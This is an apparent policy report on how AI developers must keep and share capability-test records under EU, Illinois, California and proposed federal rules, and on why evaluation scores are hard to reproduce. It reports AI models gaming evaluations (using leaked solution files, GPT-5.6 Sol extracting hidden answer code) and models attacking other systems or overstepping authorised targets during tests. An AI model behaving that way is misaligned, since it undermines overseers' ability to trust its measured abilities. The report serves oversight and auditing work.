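| Transcripts | Five or more random samples per relevant evaluation, and any that materially inform the understanding of a risk | A stated duty to keep the rest |
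| Score of each run | All relevant results | Any express demand for run-by-run scores |
| Analysis code | A description of the scoring | The code |
| Discarded runs, with reasons | Relevant results, and key decisions | Runs that the provider considers irrelevant |
| The model itself | Nothing | The weights, which the provider may delete |

The AI Office could partly *reconstruct* a test from these records. It could *reproduce* the reported score only if the provider had chosen to supply each run's score, and it would need to ask for more information to *replicate* the test.

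The random samples are the most original part of the Code's rules. They can reveal a fault in a test, but five samples are too few to show how often it occurred. Suppose the model used a leaked solution file in 16 of the 100 runs in the third round. Five runs drawn at random would include at least one of these about 59% of the time. If the model had used a leaked file in only three runs, the chance would be about 14%. A reader who found such a run could not tell whether there were 16 or three, and whether the published 41 was fair depends on that difference.

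The AI Office could settle the matter only by using its right to request further samples, and only if the transcripts still exist. The promise to supply them on request implies that the provider will keep them, but the Code doesn't specify how long. The provider also draws the sample itself, and nobody can check that it drew at random without seeing the full set.

Samwald and colleagues expect providers to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, and these need not meet the standard in the appendix on rigour. A provider can also skip outside evaluation and a published summary if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which requires, among other conditions, that it score no higher on relevant benchmarks. As with the American clause, a company that shelves a model after alarming results never owes a Model Report.

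### Who may read the records

In Europe, a regulator receives a substantial account of the tests without first having to suspect a problem, which neither American act would have provided for.

Under Article 91, the Commission can also require a provider to produce its documentation and any further information needed to show compliance, and a provider that answers with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. That rule could apply to a developer that left a round of testing out of its answer.

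If the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts to do this. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers how these experts are selected and the technical means by which providers must grant access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The draft allowed the Commission to demand access through programming interfaces, source code, model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model, according to the law firm CMS.

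Together, these powers could give the AI Office everything a replication needs: the tasks, harness and settings as documents under Article 91, and the model itself under Article 92. No outsider in New York or California has both. But the AI Office can obtain only files and weights that the provider has kept, and it needs staff who can run the test. The Commission is building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade report.

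Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, covers anything the AI Office receives and protects trade secrets, among other things. Researchers and journalists therefore cannot expect to read a Model Report. Under the Code, providers publish a summarised version with "high-level descriptions" of the results, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

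Outside evaluators see more than the public does. The Code requires providers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release, and to give them adequate access, computing power for repeat runs, and enough time, typically at least 20 business days. The evaluators should also get the test sets and past evaluation results "as appropriate." An evaluator who received both could rerun the hacking test and would also learn about the 57. But providers and evaluators could disagree about what is appropriate to share, and a provider that searches early and finds nobody suitable may go ahead without an outside evaluation, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.

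After release, the provider must give further independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These evaluators have no stated right to the provider's test harness or tasks. They can run their own tests and contradict a published score, but they may not be able to work out why the results differ.

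### Signatories and other providers

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. A company that signs the whole Code doesn't necessarily have to produce Model Reports, because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

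Meta has not signed the Code, according to a report published just before enforcement began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list of signatories. Non-signatories must still comply with the Act, but they can choose how to show it. The Act gives them a good deal of freedom over records, since Annex XI requires a detailed description and doesn't mention random samples or reproducibility. In practice, the AI Office will probably measure their documents against the Code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes the choice as signing the Code or complying with its three chapters another way.

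The chapter's opening objectives state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, although the Commission presents the Code as a way to show compliance with less paperwork and more legal certainty.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a news agency report on cash.ch. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

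The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and Mätzler to 24 August. The earlier date fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. One set of requests covered safety and security, independent external evaluations, and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and training data.

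Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about twenty companies received the copyright questions. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation, so it began its enforcement with one of the parts of the Code closest to replication.

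The requests were not as clearly binding as some headlines suggested. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information". When a simple request concerns an AI system rather than a model, a company may decline to answer, though it can be fined for a false answer. Mondaq describes no such choice for providers of general-purpose models and calls the requests legally binding.

The Commission took a sharper tone in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other companies' systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

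### Too heavy or too loose

Complaints about the Code's burden concern both the work it requires and the standards it sets. A provider of a model with systemic risk must write a long report before each release, update it at least every six months for its most capable models unless little has changed, and find and equip outside evaluators. Many of the requirements use words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". Others demand the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, so a provider can match its competitors and still fall short. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

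The safety chapter may also come to cover more companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the chapter's drafting wrote that they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They noted that the threshold of 10^25 operations had covered a handful of models when the Act passed. As more companies train models of that size, rules written for the richest developers could apply to firms with far fewer staff. The Code reduces this burden by letting small and medium-sized companies write less detailed reports.

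The same vague words also support the argument that the rules are too loose. A provider can easily present a model favourably if it decides for itself which results are relevant, which samples are random and how to show reproducibility. The companies that would most need supervision can also decline to sign.

Campaigners have focused on whether the Commission will use its powers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the broad access to models in the draft implementing regulation and asked for seven changes to it. In a letter before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

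Both complaints have some merit because they concern different parts of the rules. Most of the cost comes from the testing, the outside evaluators and the report. Keeping the transcripts, task files and code from tests a provider has already paid for would add little to that cost, but the Code never plainly requires providers to keep them. A one-line amendment requiring providers to keep the complete files for the same ten years would help replication more than requiring further description.

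The AI Office's recent work has concentrated on evaluators instead. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which the office published in October 2026, describes a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The next month the office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, staff and documentation over an extended period. An evaluator with that access could find the third round of the hacking test in the developer's files. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves open what such evaluators may publish and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay their findings.

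## Records for auditors: Illinois's SB 315 and the audit workpaper standard

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to hire an auditor every year, a more familiar kind of outsider than the EU's embedded evaluators. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the law takes much of its content from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires an audit. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have checked developers' compliance with its replication clause. SB 315 requires an auditor but has no replication clause and no duty to keep test records.

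### What an Illinois auditor can examine

The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires an annual audit of every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10. Like New York's amended act, Section 10 requires developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit therefore covers published test results. In the hacking example, an auditor would have to decide whether the published 41 was misleading given the 57 from the third round, and would need that round's transcripts to do so.

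The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The act does not mention test logs, but a developer would struggle to argue that they are unnecessary for checking a summary of test results. To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and forbid notes or copies.

But this right covers only files that still exist. A developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", and anything it redacts from a published document for five years. It does not have to keep transcripts, scores or settings. A developer that released its model in February could delete its third-round files in March and give the auditor only the fourth-round files in December.

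The auditor could still add up the fourth-round scores and confirm the 41. The history of changes to the harness might show that someone had doubled the token limit and then restored it, and an email or slide might still contain the 57. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, which could include rules on who may discard a run. Its report must describe the nature of the information it reviewed, so a careful auditor could disclose that the earlier rounds were missing, but could not work out whether 41 was a fair figure.

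Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The act exempts any of the auditor's working papers that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, but gives officials no right to demand them.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York. The list of violations is also the same as New York's, except that it adds failing to have the audit done. Refusing to give the auditor a file is not on the list, although the Attorney General could argue that an audit without access is not the audit the act requires. That argument would not cover transcripts the developer deleted before the auditor arrived, unless the developer had promised in its framework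 to keep them. An engineer responsible for managing these risks who knew about the 57 would be legally protected if they reported a misleading summary to the Attorney General. Such a report may be the most likely way for a deleted round to be discovered.

### The workpaper standard

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies, sets its record-keeping rule in *AS 1215*. The version effective from 15 December 2026 requires audit records to contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the nature, timing, extent and results of the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. The records must also show who did and reviewed the work, and when. The standard defines an experienced auditor as someone with a reasonable understanding of auditing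 who has studied the company's industry.

The 2002 act also calls for documentation "in sufficient detail to support the conclusions reached", as the PCAOB quotes it in its background notes. On its own, that wording would favour a one-sided file, as would a narrow reading of SB 1047's "used in the assessment". The standard prevents this by requiring the file to include information the auditor identified on significant issues that contradicts the final conclusions, along with what the auditor did about it.

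Auditors must keep the file for seven years from the date they allow the company to use their report. They must assemble the final version within 14 days of that date, a limit the board cut from 45 days, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). After that they may not delete anything, and anything they add must carry the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it. If the file does not show that the auditors did a piece of work, they need other persuasive evidence that they did it, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

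If the developer's test team had worked under these rules, the file would have included the third round, because a score of 57 contradicts the conclusion that the model is below the 50% threshold. The team would also have had to record how it dealt with that result, including its count of the leaked-file successes. The crash-ridden first round doesn't contradict the conclusion, so a brief note on it would probably be enough. These rules offer a workable way to handle discarded runs, which the replication clause left open.

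The standard also lets an auditor who checks every fortieth invoice record only the source, the starting point and the interval. Anyone with the invoices can then draw the same sample again. A similar record from an AI provider would let the EU's AI Office check whether the five transcripts in a Model Report were chosen at random, if the provider still had the full set of transcripts.

### Understanding a test or rerunning it

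Judging "sufficient detail" by whether an experienced reader can understand the file has advantages over relying on the unnamed third party in the American clause. A court or regulator can ask a specialist whether the file makes sense, without needing the model, the computing power or permission to run a dangerous test. The standard is also suited to finding selective reporting, which depends on reconstructing what the developer did.

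A reader can understand a test from a good description and still be unable to repeat it. For example, a file might describe a grader that compares two strings, and the reader would accept this, even though running the code would reveal a bug that marked correct answers wrong. Repeating the test requires working copies of the tasks, harness and grader. A law could require developers to keep both the description and these files.

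A bigger difficulty is that the standard relies on an established profession. Experienced auditors broadly agree on what a proper file looks like, and official inspectors read some files to judge the quality of the work. AI evaluation has little of this. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told California legislators that year that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' conduct and sufficient resources. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which in finance would include rules about workpapers. Whether it does so for AI is unclear. An auditor whom the developer forbids to copy or remove anything can also hardly build a file of evidence. The file could stay on the developer's premises under the auditor's control,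 but the act does not provide for that.

AS 1215 governs the auditor's papers, while federal securities law separately requires listed companies to keep accurate books for the auditor to inspect. In an AI audit, the test logs are the equivalent of those books. Illinois requires the audit but does not require companies to keep the logs.

### California and the federal bill

California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 178 of that year's statutes (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) defines this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documentation for at least ten years, three years longer than the PCAOB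 requires (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). An executive order of 18 September moved some of the law's deadlines forward by about a year.

Neither AB 1405 nor its companion, SB 813, requires developers to hire an auditor, so the ten-year rule will preserve papers from whatever audits companies choose to commission. The rule applies to auditors and does not cover developers' own logs. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance opposed them, arguing that a separate California regime would further fragment regulation while national and international standards were still developing.

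The proposed federal law comes closer to a duty to keep test records. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's bill in a text dated 22 July, has two tiers. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million would need an annual audit much like Illinois's. The auditor would have access to records, staff and systems as well as materials, and a developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day. But the audit would test only whether the developer had followed its framework, which is a narrower scope than in Illinois, and the developer would have to keep only the report.

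The second tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months. Both the developer and the verifier would have to keep each report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years, and give them to federal officials on request. The Commerce Department could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings.

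A transcript that the verifier relied on would count as supporting material. The third round of the hacking test might not count if the developer never showed it to the verifier, or if the verifier took "supporting" to exclude contrary evidence. Borrowing the PCAOB's words about contradictory information would make clear that contrary evidence counts. The penalty provision for this tier also leaves the record-keeping subsection off its list of violations that can be fined. A court could still order a developer to comply, and a verifier that failed to keep its records could lose its licence.

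| Text | Who keeps records | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developer | The audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus five years |
| AB 1405 (California) | Auditor | Audit reports and supporting documentation | At least ten years |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer | The audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus five years |
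| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developer and verifier | Assessment reports and supporting materials | At least five years |
| AS 1215 (financial audits) | Auditor | The full audit file, including contradictory evidence | Seven years |

### Who pays the auditor

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework" (quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has little reason to look for results the developer left out.

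SB 315 only partly protects auditors' independence. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the outcome. But the developer can still choose a firm known to be lenient and replace one that found something embarrassing. The act has no rule on rotating auditors, and its fines apply to developers, so a careless auditor risks only its reputation.

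AB 1405 is stricter. It rules out any financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity, and auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. The April 2025 version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it, which Illinois's text does not address. These rules remove particular conflicts, but auditors would still want to be hired again.

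The federal bill's second tier changes the incentives most. The verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress it. The lead partner must certify that the report omits no material information, and the report must describe any limits on access. The government must revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended adequate fixes that the developer did not make. A verifier could therefore lose its business over a hidden 57, which gives it its own reason to insist that the developer keep records of every round. The bill weakens this incentive by making licensed verifiers immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

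Audits need both preserved files and auditors with an incentive to ask for them. Even AS 1215 requires auditors to record only the contradictory information they have *identified*, so an auditor who never asks about discarded rounds has nothing to record. Illinois could address much of this by requiring developers to give the auditor a signed list of every round of testing, with its score and, if it was set aside, the reason, and to keep the logs until the audit is over. The auditor could then check a few entries and compare the list with the developer's computing records to see whether any rounds were missing.

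## Rerunning an automated capability test

Even with a complete list of test rounds, an auditor would have to rerun the test to learn whether the published score can be reproduced, and that takes far more material than a system card contains. Agentic tests, in which a model works through a task step by step on a computer, are especially hard to repeat because the score also depends on the surrounding software and machines. The hacking example is an agentic test, and an outsider would need everything in this table to replicate it.

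| Field | What the file holds | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and system prompt | The exact version, and the standing instructions it received | The outsider tests a different model with the same name |
| Safeguards | Which refusals, filters and monitors were on | A low score may reflect blocked attempts rather than a lack of ability |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, and the service that ran the model | The rerun measures a weaker or stronger setting |
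| Harness code | Prompts, memory handling and the rules for ending a run | Nobody can tell the model's contribution from the software's |
| Tools and container | The programs available, and a copy of the virtual machine | A missing tool blocks a solution, or a leaked file gives it away |
| Hardware limits | Processor and memory limits, and what happens when a run exceeds them | Crashes count as failures |
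| Task set and version | The task files, answer key and version number | The two scores cover different tasks |
| Number of attempts | Attempts per task, with the result of each | Nobody can separate luck from a real difference |
| Budget | Token and time limits for each run | A tight limit hides an ability |
| Grader and its rules | The grading code or instructions, and the treatment of cheating | The same transcripts produce different scores |
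| Transcripts | Every run in full | Cheating and broken tasks go unnoticed |
| Exclusions | Every run or task left out, with the date and reason | A faulty run looks the same as an unwelcome one |
| Analysis code | The program that turns results into the published figure | Mistakes in the calculation stay hidden |

Developers and outside testers have measured the effect of several of these fields. Some change a score by more than 16 points, the difference between the hacking developer's scores of 41 and 57.

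### The model and its settings

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which most rivals scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that built the test, got about 10%. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3, and the problem set had since changed. Dataconomy (2025) attributes the higher score to what OpenAI's chief research officer called "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power for each answer. OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Both scores may therefore have been accurate, but outsiders couldn't work out how much of the gap came from the model, the computing power or the problems.

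Epoch also could not reproduce OpenAI's score for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported over 32% on FrontierMath when the model used a Python tool, but the model scored 11% in Epoch's own harness. Epoch suggested several possible causes, including a more powerful harness at OpenAI, but said, "We lack full insight into their methods", as quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

Safeguards matter most in tests of dangerous abilities. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. It is unclear from the comparison whether Astra had its safeguards on, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model itself. OpenAI also gave METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their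 own, two versions of Sol to test: the final model and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual restrictions. A file that named only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not identify which version METR had used.

The company whose servers run the model can also change the score, usually by accident. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared providers of open models, which anyone can download and serve. Some providers cut answers short, and others returned errors that counted as failures. The intermediary that sent Epoch's requests to Amazon's service didn't pass on the reasoning-effort setting, so a model performed the same at all three levels. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-percentage-point gap on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one. Testers can't record a fault they don't know about, but a record of the provider, interface and date would at least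 let someone trace it later.

### The harness and the machine

The choice of harness can change a score more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to discover the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

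The other settings affected Astra's score far more under the Standard harness than under the Provider Adapter. Changing only the reasoning effort moved the score between 17.5% and 62.7% under the Standard harness, while every setting gave at least 96.7% under the Provider Adapter.

Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had run under the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage made this mistake. OpenAI had already given some warning in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which described how retained reasoning and condensed conversations raised Sol's scores.

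ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, because one allows a fair comparison between companies and the other shows how well a model performs with its maker's features. A safety test should use the stronger harness, since anyone misusing the model could probably use the same features. However, only OpenAI could keep a full record of the 99.9% run, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. ARC Prize's transcripts of that run are therefore less complete than its transcripts of the 62.7% run.

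Such gaps are common on agentic tests, though usually smaller. Epoch reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run the company's own tooling alongside a standard set-up and publish both scores.

Memory and processor limits have a smaller effect, but testers are less likely to think of recording them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in which only the computing resources changed. Under the strictest limits, the system stopped any run that exceeded the recommended memory even for a moment, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. With no limits, the error rate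 fell to 0.5% and the score rose by 6 points.

Fewer crashes explain only part of that rise. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell but the score hardly changed, because most crashed runs would have failed anyway. With more resources than that, the model could install large software packages and find answers by brute force, so the test became easier. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, five times the baseline raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

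### Tasks, cheating and the calculation

Test makers keep repairing their tests, which improves them but makes old scores hard to check. The makers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new resource limits in version 4.0. They also removed eight of version 3.0's 74 tasks and revised 20, leaving 46 unchanged, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. If a developer recorded only the name of the test, outsiders would have to guess which problems the model had faced.

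Testers also leave tasks out. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems, as Epoch notes. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could mean anywhere from 67% to 71% on the full set, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23. Anyone who has the list of missing tasks can run them to estimate the full score.

How testers score cheating can affect the result more than all of this. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval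 from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several informative long tasks.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. All three come from the same runs, so an outsider with the transcripts and the scoring rule could check them without access to Sol. An outsider who had only the headline figure of 11.3 hours could rerun the whole test correctly with a more lenient grader and get a figure more than twenty times higher.

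Mistakes in the calculation are the easiest to find. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task, and the model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Until March 2026, METR's code penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow, so those for strong models crossed 50% at longer tasks than they should have. METR corrected this without running any model again, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

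In the same analysis, METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This describes a strictly better model, yet the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The perfect record on short tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A reader who saw only the 12-hour figure could not have guessed that occasional failures on easy tasks had raised it.

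METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a dated list of changes that includes the March correction. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside analysis, refits the data with a different statistical model, and a statistician who does some work with METR replied that its approach to one of the measures was correct.

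OpenAI's launch post for Astra was harder to follow. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the page and found that, on one evaluation, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours on 3 September and was 83% the next day. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft for the press and 99.99% in the published post. ARC Prize's figures include 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower one, so OpenAI may simply have switched from one setting to the other. A company spokesperson said, correctly, that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. With a dated list of changes, readers would not have had to guess why the scores changed.

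### Why identical reruns differ

Even an outsider who had every item in the file would probably get a different score, because a language model chooses each token partly at random. Testers can remove the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to zero. The model should then always choose the most probable token and give the same answer every time.

In practice, setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that one open model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

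The researchers traced the differences to other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is occasionally enough to change the most probable token. After the team rewrote the arithmetic to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, though a sample job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a later version of the method slowed the model down by about 34% on average. A developer could accept that slowdown for a safety test on its own servers, but an outsider who reaches the model over the internet cannot control the arithmetic.

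In an agentic test, one changed word can alter everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts at the same repair task that were identical for the first 93 tokens. The model then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other, looked for the faulty code in different places, and succeeded only in the second. The researchers ran all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature, 60,000 runs in total. Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier.

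Setting the temperature to zero cut the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4%, at its recommended temperature, to 20.4%, though another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both settings. A developer that used zero so that outsiders could repeat its hacking test might therefore report a lower score than an attacker would get. It is better to test at the setting that works best, run every task several times, and expect a rerun to give a similar overall success rate.

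### When two scores agree

The parties then need a rule for what counts as similar. A common one treats each score as a sample from a large population of similar tasks. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ tasks, they agree when

|p₁ − p₂| < 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The square root is the standard error of the difference. If the true rates are equal, the measured gap will exceed 1.96 standard errors only about one time in twenty.

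With small tests, quite different scores can count as agreeing under this rule. With 100 tasks in each run, scores of 20% and 31% agree because the margin is 12 points. In the hacking example, any rerun score from 28 to 54 would agree with the published 41, even though 54 is above the developer's threshold of 50. Shrinking the margin to 5 points would take about 740 tasks in each run, and few teams can write that many good hacking tasks.

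The rule is also too lenient when the outsider reruns the *same* tasks, because it allows for chance in which tasks the testers picked. According to METR, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third and always fails at another third, so only the remaining tasks make its score vary from run to run. Measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues are consistent with this. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of 500 tasks, which by the formula implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points between runs, but the measured figure was 1.1.

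Suppose the hacking test had 33 tasks that the model solves half the time, and that it always solves or always fails each of the others. If nothing changed between two runs, their scores would differ by more than about 8 points only one time in twenty, so a rerun that scored 51 would be good evidence that something had changed since the first run's 41. The file needs the result of every attempt at every task so that outsiders can do this calculation.

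Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical spread between runs in their data, testers need about nine full runs of each system to reliably detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. One run is enough for a 10-point difference.

Epoch AI applied a similar test to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found no significant difference between its own scores and those the top models' developers had reported. This is reassuring, but with so few questions a developer's figure could be a few points too high without anyone noticing. In another Epoch experiment, a single model's scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, and those differences weren't significant either.

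Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI believes that different settings caused the gap, but notes that the exact source is hard to find because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature. The two parties can use the formula to detect a disagreement, but they need the file to explain it. A finding of "no significant difference" should count as confirmation only if the parties agreed beforehand on the largest gap they would accept and ran enough attempts to detect a bigger one.

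### Obstacles to a rerun

Most record-keeping periods, like the one in SB 1047, last longer than the models they cover remain available. Anthropic pledged in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists, but the pledge gives outsiders no right to use them. Storing weights costs little compared with keeping servers ready to run them, so a law could reasonably require developers to store the weights for as long as they keep the records, and to provide a working copy only when a regulator asks for one. Developers would also have to store the software that served the model, because the old weights might behave differently on a newer system.

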